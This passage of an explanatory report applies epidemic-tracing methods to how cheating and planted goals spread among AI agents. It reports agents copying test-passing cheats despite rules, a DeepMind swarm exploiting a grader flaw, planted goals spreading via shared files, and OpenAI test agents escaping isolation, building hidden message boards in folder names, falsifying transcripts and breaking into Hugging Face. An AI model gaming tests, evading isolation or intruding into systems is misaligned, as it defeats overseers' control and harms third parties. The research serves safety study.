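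Permission affects how often agents cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The sentence about acceptance also raised cheating among agents that had seen no cheat, so it can't have worked by showing them how to cheat.

But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated (34%). When agents worked alone, showing them a snippet of cheating code with no author or label raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Every honest solution to these problems fails a test, so code that passes is useful information whatever its label.

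Other edits to the record had uneven effects. Adding an admission that the test was faulty roughly halved copying by gpt-4.1, from 86% to 44%, and by gpt-5.6-terra, from 61% to 32%, but reduced it only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. A header marking the record as purely informational made little difference to gpt-4.1, which still copied in 80% of cases.

Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant an explicit statement that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the label experiments.

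In the epidemic model's terms, a label changes the adoption rate while the AI model and the cheat stay the same. An automatic grader that marks faulty work as accepted helps spread it, although the grader never cheats.

### Large networks and warnings

The networks of 256 agents show that starting can be hard to separate from copying even when the experimenter has planted the first cheat. Each network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 live ones, and agents saw their neighbours' code without labels. On the first problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later.

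The planted cheater had only six neighbours, at most 3% of the live agents, so even if all six copied it, most of the cheating in that first round must have started elsewhere. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they could see six honest teammates whose code had failed, while none of 155 agents in teams of the same size cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest work fail is therefore a likely cause, since it can apparently prompt an agent to start cheating without copying another.

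This makes it harder to interpret the contrast reported earlier, between 44% cheating among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Agents in the same part of a network could see many of the same failures, so some neighbours may have cheated independently for the same reason. The shape of the network seemed to matter less. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, but Vaid had too few networks to be confident of the difference.

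Honest agents could slow the spread by posting a warning that named the faulty test and the rule against exploiting it. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. In small teams with an unlabelled cheat in the record, one warning in the team chat cut the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater recommending its approach had no effect, with 53 of 84 agents cheating.

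Warnings worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted by the system. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated with that label and 20% without it. Repeating the warning helped when there was no label. With one cheater in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. The warning's position also seemed to matter. A note from an honest agent in the record itself, above that agent's code, made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it). Vaid suggests that the effect of acceptance may help explain why agents in a research swarm at Google DeepMind reported cheating to their group but failed to stop it.

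### Two rates for each model

Vaid ran the experiment with planted records on three OpenAI models, with between zero and three accepted cheats in view. Comparing their adoption rates takes a small correction, because some of the agents that saw a cheat would have cheated anyway. Let *p* be the share that cheats without seeing one and *r* the share that cheats after seeing one. If the two causes act independently, an exposed agent stays honest only when it neither starts a cheat nor adopts one, so 1 − *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *q* is the adoption rate. This gives

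*q* = (*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats | Adoption rate after one cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 85% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 49% |

The rates of starting and copying don't rise and fall together. Gpt-5.6-terra was more likely than gpt-4.1 to start cheating but much less likely to copy it. With 78 agents in each condition, the difference in starting could be due to chance, but the difference in copying is too large to be. In a team with both models, gpt-5.6-terra might start more of the cheating and gpt-4.1 might do more of the copying.

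Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its true copying rate could still be as high as 3.5%, by the same calculation as for RogueHandoff-20.

A model's maker is a poor guide to whether it spreads cheating. The results of the study discussed above suggest that OpenAI's models do and Anthropic's don't, while Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When shown ten samples of the small Qwen model's code, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different OpenAI and Anthropic models. Anthropic's models also differed within Hu and colleagues' study, where Claude Opus 5 copied in 17% of cases under the same conditions as Claude Opus 4.7.

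The tasks were also different. Vaid gave agents a task with no honest solution, explicitly prohibited cheating, and offered an honest way out. The agents in the other study had difficult but solvable problems and no such prohibition. Their reference code came from other problems, so to copy the cheat they had to recognise that an extra configuration file would also work on their own problem.

### The same model in different settings

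Hu and colleagues tested the same 14 models in several settings, so their study is the best available check on whether copying is a stable trait. The table shows how often six of the models cheated, depending on how they encountered the cheat.

| Model | Configuration cheat, in code | Exit cheat, in code | Configuration cheat, in a plan | Configuration cheat, in shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
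| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% | under 1% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% | 10% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | 0% | not tested | 0% |

The exit cheat came from a second source, the small model Gemma-3-12B, which had learned to stop the testing program before any test could fail. Its solutions often consisted of only the exit command. The researchers suggest that the configuration cheat spread better because it looks like reusable test equipment, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection to the task.

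Claude Opus 4.7 copied most readily from code, but Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, cheated more often than Claude Opus 4.7 when shown the cheat as a plan. Llama's failure to copy cheats from code therefore doesn't show that it is unwilling to cheat. It may not have spotted the trick in the code samples, whereas a plan can state what to do. Hu and colleagues note that low copying rates in general can reflect a lack of ability as well as good training. GPT-5.5 is a capable model, so inability is a less likely explanation for its low rates.

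Even GPT-5.5 copied more under pressure. In another version of the experiment, a model that failed its first attempt received the error report and could try again up to seven times. GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in 25% of the tasks it had failed at first, Claude Opus 5 in 44%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only 18%. But these figures leave out every task a model passed on its first attempt, even if it passed by cheating, so a model that readily cheats on its first attempt may look better in this test than it should.

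Whether a model takes up an idea can also depend on the idea. *Mind Viruses* reports experiments in which one agent in a team of six was told to spread an idea. Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a campaign for whale welfare but not an ideology of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash took up both. All the ideas were planted, so these experiments don't measure how often either model would come up with one by itself.

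### How honest work changes who amplifies

A model that copies readily still may not amplify a cheat, because what counts is the mixture of work that it passes on. Hu and colleagues worked out the condition for chains in which each agent sees *k* passing solutions from the one before. Suppose that a small fraction *x* of those solutions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is then about *kx*. Let θ₁ be the probability that an agent which sees exactly one cheat produces another, and *u*₀ the probability that an agent which sees none passes the tests. If agents never start the cheat themselves, the fraction of cheats among the next agent's passing solutions is about *kx*θ₁/*u*₀. Each step therefore multiplies a small fraction of cheats by

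R = *k*θ₁ / *u*₀.

If an agent sees five solutions, has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat, and passes 80% of problems without cheating, R is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and cheating dies out. On harder problems, where the same agent passes only 25% without cheating, R is 2 and cheating spreads. This happens because the agent produces fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats, not because it is more willing to cheat.

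The measurements agree with this account. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with comments justifying them. Without the comments, or on the full set of problems, R was below 1. The researchers then added honest solutions to the pool of work in the hard-problem chains. They calculated that cheating should stop growing once these made up about 53% of the candidate solutions. Cheating grew with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%.

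Gemini 3.1 Pro thus amplified one cheat when the problems were hard and the cheat came with a persuasive excuse, but the same cheat died out when the model was given an ordinary mix of problems.

### How far origination depends on the setting

Origination rates vary at least as much. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) introduced the set of faulty tests that Vaid later used. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one group of tasks under loose instructions, but on 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate also varied by type of task. With a single wrong answer in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems drawn from real software projects and on 2.9% of self-contained programming puzzles.

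Giving models an explicit option to hand the task back to a person also reduced cheating, but more for some models than others. On the software projects with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Vaid used programming puzzles, a strict rule and an option to abort, all of which make honesty more likely, so the 7% rate for lone agents is probably nearer the bottom of the range than the middle.

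Claude Opus 4.7 cheated at very different rates in two sets of tests. In the control experiments of Hu and colleagues, where it saw code from models that had never properly learned the cheat, it cheated in at most 1% of cases. In Anthropic's tests on impossible coding tasks, as summarised by the technology website All Things How, it tried to cheat 45% of the time. That rate fell to 12.5% with a system prompt that discouraged cheating. The previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same 45% rate by default but still cheated 37.5% of the time with that prompt. A test using only the default prompt would suggest that the two versions originate cheating equally often.

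The model still matters, since different models gave very different results under identical conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the configuration cheat in every setting the researchers tried, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, though it was tested on only one kind of task. But none of these experiments justifies calling a model an originator or an amplifier without also naming the behaviour, the instructions, the task and how the model was exposed. The pigs on the Malaysian farm also changed roles as conditions changed. Longer instructions or harder problems can change an AI agent's role within a day, so rates measured before an incident may not apply to the sessions involved in it.

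## Working out who passed a behaviour to whom

After a real incident, an investigator has to start from the records it left behind. The usual goal is a transmission tree, which links each case to its parent, the case that infected it. Epidemiologists first compared virus genes only to check a single suspected link. *Molecular Infectious Disease Epidemiology* describes two early HIV investigations. In one, genetic comparison confirmed that five patients had caught the virus at a dental practice in Florida. In the other, it ruled out an HIV-positive surgeon in Baltimore as the source of a patient's infection.

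Reconstructing a whole transmission tree is harder, because most cases have many possible sources. *Methods Combining Genomic and Epidemiological Data in the Reconstruction of Transmission Trees* (Duault, Durand and Canini, 2022) identifies 22 methods that combine pathogen genetic data with evidence such as symptom dates. AI systems leave comparable evidence in timestamps, logs of what each session read, and the wording of what it wrote.

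### How timing, contacts and content can mislead

Researchers usually can't check a reconstructed transmission tree because they don't know the true one. *Bayesian inference of transmission chains* (Campbell, Cori and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by simulating outbreaks of Ebola and SARS, so the source of every infection is known. Timing alone identified the right source for only 9% of Ebola cases and 10% of SARS cases, because dates can rule out people who fell ill too late but leave nearly everyone else as a possible source.

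Adding a perfect genome sequence for every case raised accuracy to 29% for Ebola and 70% for SARS, whose genes change more between patients. Contact records could help more than genomes. With 60% of contacts reported, and two contacts per person that had not spread the disease, combining timing with contacts identified the source of 44% of Ebola cases. With complete records and no irrelevant contacts, it identified the source of almost all of them.

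Results from a real outbreak were similar. Robert, Tsui and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the value of viral genomics when inferring who infected whom*, studied 86 Ebola cases from Guinea. Using only symptom onset dates, they found an average of 44 possible parents per case. Genome data cut this to 11, but only 15 of the 86 cases had one parent that was clearly the most likely. The genomes also revealed two probable mistakes by the contact tracers. They had put one patient in a chain with people carrying a distinctly different virus, and another in the wrong chain, apparently because of a misrecorded date.

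AI logs can have the same faults. Agents that receive the same faulty test at the same moment may all cheat within a minute, which looks like rapid spread even if none has seen another's work. A log can show that a session opened a file but not that the file influenced the session, and the log will miss anything a user pasted in from elsewhere. Similar wording may come from shared weights. It also doesn't show who copied whom, and Robert and colleagues make the same point about ordinary gene sequences.

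Treating any one kind of record as certain is risky. In data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, two people could plausibly have infected the same patient. One had a reported contact with the patient, but their viruses differed by seven mutations. The other had no reported contact, but a virus only one mutation away. Campbell and colleagues weighed the evidence together and gave the second person a 78% probability of being the source. When they assumed that every reported contact was an infection, the method produced practically a single transmission tree, which would have looked like a confident answer to an investigator who saw only that tree, but fitted the dates and genetic data much worse.

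### Two possible parents and a misspelling

Suppose sessions A and B have each saved code containing the same cheat. Session C opens both files at 10:00 and writes the cheat at 10:05. The timing and the reading log fit A and B equally well as the source. Based on earlier tests, the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that C came up with the cheat without copying, which leaves 45% each for A and B.

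A's file has a comment in which "expected" appears as "expceted", and B's does not. Suppose that this misspelling turns up in 70% of code copied from A and in one in 1,000 pieces of other code. If C's code contains it, the investigator multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the misspelling under that explanation:

- copied from A: 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315
- copied from B: 0.45 × 0.001 = 0.00045
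- started by itself: 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001

Dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the new probabilities. The numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Explanation | Before checking the wording | C has the misspelling | C doesn't have it | C has it, but C's model makes this mistake 20% of the time anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C copied A | 45% | 99.8% | 20% | 74% |
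| C copied B | 45% | 0.1% | 66% | 21% |
| C started by itself | 10% | under 0.1% | 15% | 5% |

A shared oddity is strong evidence of copying, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it, because a session that copies an idea often rewrites it. Vaid's first experiment was an extreme case, in which every cheating agent wrote its own code. As the last column shows, the investigator also needs clean sessions of C's model to tell a copied mistake from a habit of the model.

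The calculation compares only the explanations on the list. If A had taken the misspelling from an older file that C had also read, A and C would be siblings, and the 99.8% would be wrong.

Wording becomes less useful for tracing an idea over longer chains. In one set of experiments in *Mind Viruses*, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some planted ideas kept spreading while their content changed. For example, a message about American dominance turned into a concern for the stability of Linux computers. The first and last messages would look unrelated if compared on their own, although each agent had taken the idea from the one before.

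Similar language can also appear without a common ancestor. In the same study, many of the planted messages drifted towards talk of resonance, echoes and mirrors, even though their subjects were quite different. The researchers had used a language model to revise the messages, and the wording it tends to produce may explain part of the resemblance. Two systems that both talk about resonance may therefore never have been in contact.

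### A tree of spread through shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies transmission trees to AI assistants. The researchers simulated 36 small workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 people who had their own assistants. The assistants had private memories and could not message one another, but their users asked them to read and write files that other people's assistants later read. In each simulation, the researchers planted a goal in one file and tracked it as it passed from files to assistants' memories and back into files. The goals ranged from a false belief about the user's favourite drink to running an attacker's software.

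They also ran three larger simulations for each model, with 30 assistants and three planted files. Every assistant in a simulation ran on the same model. The first three columns of figures below come from the small simulations and the last two from the large ones.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Adoption rate after reading a file with the goal | Runs in which the goal travelled at least four hops | New cases per early case | New cases per later case |
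|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 24% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 44% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 61% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The models differed more in how often they passed the goal on than in how readily they adopted it. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the goal into more than four fifths of the files they wrote after adopting it, and the other two models did so about half as often. In the large simulations, the goal reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6 and at least 90% of those running the other models. The longest chains of transmission had eight hops.

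In the table, "early" assistants adopted the goal by time step 15 and "later" ones in steps 16 to 30, in runs of 51 to 55 steps. The early figures come from only 19 to 30 assistants per model. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest early figure, but one assistant passed the goal to 19 others, and without it the figure would be about 1.4. Some fall over time is also unavoidable, because each assistant has at most one parent and so the average number of new cases per case over a whole run can't exceed 1. If early cases average more than one, the cases after them must average less than one.

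Of the 318 assistants that adopted the goal, 53% passed it to nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. Chance would produce some of this concentration. If every assistant were equally infectious and caused 0.9 new cases on average, about 41% would still infect nobody and the top fifth would cause just over half of the transmissions. Chance alone seems to explain the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose top fifth caused 49% of transmissions and whose assistants each infected at most three others. For the other models, the concentration is greater than chance would produce, and it seems to come from the assistants' positions in the network, because each of the three biggest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run.

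These findings depend on how the researchers chose parents. They took the last file an assistant had read before adopting the goal, provided the file was planted or its author had already adopted the goal. But an author that has adopted the goal may still write a file that doesn't contain it, so the rule can pick a harmless file. The rule may also favour widely read authors, because their files are more likely to be the last ones read, which would exaggerate how concentrated the spread was.

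Two checks suggest that the rule usually identified the right source. The researchers had examined the chosen file for the goal in 24 cases, and found it in 23. And 90% of the assistants that picked up the goal from others had read no file known to contain it before the one the rule chose, so there was rarely another candidate. However, those 24 cases are a small share of the total, and the researchers did not examine some files.

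In the main experiments, a service outside the assistants restored the planted text at each step, so copies did not accumulate the small changes that distinguish one parent from another. Comparing their wording therefore could not have helped much in working out which assistant passed the text to which.

The generation interval, the time between an assistant adopting the goal and each transmission it caused, had a median of ten time steps for every model. This mostly reflects how often the simulation gave assistants a turn, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the models pass things on.

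Files could keep the goal available after all the assistants had stopped writing about it. One file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. In another run, the first assistant to read a planted file never adopted the goal, but three others read the same file later, and 25 of the run's 28 cases descend from them. In a third run, one family of cases stopped growing for 23 steps and then resumed. An investigator who saw only the assistants might mistake such a revival for a second, independent start.

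### Adopting an idea without passing it on

A tree can show that an assistant infected nobody, but not why. *Mind Viruses* recorded which agent was responsible each time an idea failed to spread in a paired meeting. When the carrier had stored the idea in the file loaded into its instructions at the start of every session, it passed the idea on in 55% of meetings. The carrier failed to spread it in 23%, and the other agent didn't take it up in 22%. When the idea was only in an ordinary file, it spread in 17% of meetings, and the carrier was at fault in 68%, often because it overlooked the instruction to spread the idea. The same agent could therefore spread an idea often or rarely, depending on where it had saved it.

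The results also varied by model. In the team experiments, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model took up the ideology of AI supremacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. When the researchers switched to paired meetings and planted instructions to carry out an action, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both susceptible, to about the same degree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted. Even when the instructions were in its own file, it refused to follow them, deleted them and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4's resistance in the first experiment was evidently a response to that ideology, so it would have been a poor guide to the model's part in a different outbreak.

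### Who started the cheating in DeepMind's swarm

The researchers in those experiments planted all the behaviours, so they knew where each one began. In a 2026 Google DeepMind study, agents cheated without anyone planting the behaviour. Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* both describe the study in detail. The researchers asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another, and read a library to which the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

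The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and at about that time an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Refused or hesitated at first, then used it |
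| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or reported the flaw |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed it |

There is strong evidence that prover-theta was the originator. Its fraudulent proof came first, and it recorded the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough worth keeping. There is also good evidence that other agents copied it. The Next Web reports that agents searching the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, worked out the trick and wrote it into their own notes. Some agents that adopted the trick also recorded their reasons. One had seen others cheat without consequences and concluded that the threatened penalty "now appears to be a bluff". Once a problem was solved, it also closed to everyone else, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on.

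Neither account identifies where each of the other cheats came from, and a few may have been independent discoveries despite the evidence for copying. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in separate runs, so prover-theta was not the only agent capable of finding such a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore had an appreciable origination rate on this task. Removing prover-theta would probably have delayed the cheating in that run without preventing it.

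All the agents ran on the same model, so differences between models can't explain why some started cheating and others copied them. More likely reasons are circumstances such as the problem an agent was working on or what it had read in the library. The library and the grader together multiplied the cheating, because every cheat the grader accepted immediately became an example that the whole swarm could see.

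An agent can also know about a cheat without adopting it. An agent called prover-rho tested the flaw, confirmed that it worked and declined to use it. It then posted a warning that began "I discovered the exploit" and named the general method. A text search for the first agent to claim the discovery could easily pick out prover-rho. The warning also gave others a hint about the method, though neither account reports that anyone used the hint.

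An investigator who has an agent's saved context can rerun the agent with one item removed. If an agent that had started cheating stops when the fraudulent proofs are missing from its library, it probably cheated because of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a related method for failures in teams of agents. The method maps which steps depended on which, narrows down the candidates, and then considers how the outcome would have changed if a candidate step had been different. This should help separate the decisive error from its later and often more visible effects.

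### Estimating influence from timestamps

Sometimes investigators know when a behaviour appeared in each system but have no logs of who read what. Social media researchers have long had this problem. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) studied which communities start image memes and which spread them. They collected 160 million images posted over 13 months on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and /pol/, a political board on 4chan, and grouped the near-identical ones. They treated The_Donald, a pro-Trump section of Reddit, as a fifth community.

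They used a statistical model called a Hawkes process, in which each post temporarily raises the chance of further posts. For community *i*, the expected rate of posts at time *t* is

rate_i(t) = μ_i + Σ w_j→i × f(t − t_k),

where the sum runs over all earlier posts. The background rate μ_i covers posts that no earlier post in the data explains. The weight w_j→i is the average number of extra posts in community *i* caused by one post in community *j*, and *f* describes how this effect is spread over the time since the earlier post, *t*_k.

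The fitted model can be used to divide responsibility for each post among the communities. Suppose that when a meme appears on Reddit, 20% of the posting rate at that moment is Reddit's background rate, 60% comes from an earlier post on /pol/, and 20% comes from one on Twitter. If the Twitter post was half due to /pol/, then /pol/ gets 70% of the responsibility, Reddit 20% and Twitter 10%.

By this measure, /pol/ was the strongest outside influence on Reddit, Gab and The_Donald, but not on Twitter. Its influence came from the number of memes it posted, since every 100 led to only about 4 posts elsewhere, compared with 46 for every 100 on The_Donald. In total, memes on /pol/ led to about 69,000 posts elsewhere and those on The_Donald to about 38,000, although The_Donald had posted only a twentieth as many. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that users of /pol/ produced a huge number of memes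 and only the best spread further. They built their groups from images found on /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, so they would have missed memes that circulated only on Twitter and the rest of Reddit.

The method fits the calculations for AI sessions if each community is replaced by an AI model. The weights are then the entries of the next-generation matrix, and the background rates give the number of seeds. Timestamps could then show whether one model starts most of the cheating or each model starts its own, which counts alone could not.

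The method has two serious problems. First, if a developer gives the same faulty test to two models and one works slightly faster, the method may wrongly identify the faster model as an influence on the slower one. The same error can occur with memes, since an election can prompt people on several sites to post at once. Second, the background rate covers more than origination, because it includes anything that came from a source outside the data.

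That outside source may be a person. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines the claims of consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans that made headlines when they spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Judging by when the agents posted, none of these began with an agent that was clearly acting on its own. After the platform restarted, anti-human content became about a seventh as common, while talk of secret languages fell by only about a third. The paper concludes that people had probably prompted much of the material that made headlines and kept it going. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement, but anyone who fitted a model to the agents' posts alone would have concluded that the agents started all of it.

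### When only a snapshot is left

The hardest case is when investigators know which systems show a behaviour and how they are connected, but not when each system started showing it. Shah and Zaman (2009) worked out how well anyone could find the source of a rumour under these conditions in *Rumors in a Network*. They assumed that the rumour starts at one point, passes along each link at the same average rate, and is never forgotten.

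The method counts the orders in which the rumour could have spread from each candidate. For example, if three neighbours in a long line, A, B and C, have all heard it, the only possible order starting from A is A, B, C, and the only one starting from C is C, B, A. There are two starting from B, which are B, A, C and B, C, A. If each order is equally likely, B is the best guess, with a probability of one half.

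When a rumour spreads along a line of people, the best guess at its source becomes less likely to be right as more people hear it. If five people have heard it, the middle one is the source 37.5% of the time, but with 101 people this falls to about 8%. In a branching network where everyone has three neighbours, the chance of identifying the source levels off at a quarter as the rumour spreads. Finding roughly where the rumour started is easier. In simulations on maps of the internet and the US power grid, the best guess was either the source or within a few links of it.

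A list of suspects should help more in some cases than in others. Dong, Zhang and Tan (2013) found in *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* that the source of a rumor is hardest to identify when the suspects form a single connected group. AI agents that work as a team are often connected in this way.

The weakest part of the method for AI behaviours is its assumption of a single source. If two sessions at opposite ends of a network each start a cheat and the two outbreaks meet, the best guess will tend to be a session between them that only copied the cheat.

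## Tracing the message boards built by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared server. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

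Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers the attack and the months before it. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three reconstructed the agents' actions from records they examined over six days at OpenAI's offices.

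### From a stray file to a message board

The server stored software packages that agents needed for their work. Agents in many separate training and testing runs used it with the same login, so one agent could find whatever another had left there.

On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't reach. During a long search for a workaround, it accidentally left a file on the server. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find notes like this one, and over time they added their own.

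The starting date depends on how an investigator defines a case. A timeline at the end of OpenAI's report lists an even earlier file, which agents wrote to the server on 20 April. If a case means writing any file there, the behaviour began in April or before. If it means trying to contact another agent, the behaviour began on 12 May and started to spread on 13 May.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the message board. An internal team saw an agent using it around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic put the server out of action. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents that OpenAI had trained while the old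 board existed had built a new one, this time by writing messages in folder names.

### How the investigators traced the messages

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the July board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The board's 1.2 million entries made up over 70,000 messages and files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Each transcript showed what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. By matching the two records, the investigators could often see which agent wrote a message, which agent read it and what the reader did next, which can't be determined from timestamps and similar wording alone.

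The first transcripts the investigators received would have given a misleading picture. OpenAI had picked out about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators took 15 messages about Hugging Face and looked for their authors in this set, they found only three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six, so most of the agents involved were evidently missing. OpenAI then supplied a partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for mentions of the board.

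The investigators repeated the check with 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and an author, or a likely one, for another six. That total of 99 is far better than the earlier three out of 15, though with a sample of 100 the true share could be as low as 95%. Because many transcripts have gaps, the investigators estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Agents also passed some material through other parts of the server and through outside services, but the investigators believe these carried only a small minority of the traffic.

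The order of events is less certain than the authorship. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests of this method, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model and one of the two models in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, apparently only as small tests. The count of 700 attackers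 is approximate because it comes from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's sweeps through the transcripts.

OpenAI set the dates the review covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes critics who considered those terms too narrow for an independent investigation. The most important limit for tracing is that the review didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Nearly everything known about the events of May therefore comes from OpenAI alone. One exception is a transcript from 26 June that OpenAI shared at the investigators' request. It shows an agent discovering a message board on the old server.

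### The founder and its successor

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main July board. It concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to exploit could not give it what it needed. It had already discovered that it could create folders on the server, and around 23:00 UTC on 8 July it used a folder name to ask other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

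After the tests resumed, other agents began using another part of the server as a board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 started its own, unaware of theirs. PHASEONE10841 is the index case of the larger outbreak only because its board attracted more agents.

The main board's founding time is open to interpretation. OpenAI dates the board's first message to 16:01 UTC, about seven hours before the message that Wijk and colleagues treat as the first. The two times may refer to different events, since PHASEONE10841 created test folders about seven hours before it used one to contact anyone.

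The reasoning of the agent PHASEONE10841 would have misled an investigator who relied on it. When other agents began to post, PHASEONE10841 concluded that many had discovered messaging at the same moment, although its own message had inspired them.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. It named itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the last part of the name), and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so it could take over the work. While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big], which puts the true share between 15% and 49%.

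Neither of these agents led the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 asked on 9 July whether anyone had a login for the site, because it thought a dataset there might be useful. An agent called 38148c found working logins on 10 July and a way into the company's systems early the next morning. Another agent repeated the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

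This is a very high adoption rate, but there is no comparison group. OpenAI chose nearly all the transcripts because they mentioned the board, so we can't tell from them how often agents that never found the board attacked Hugging Face.

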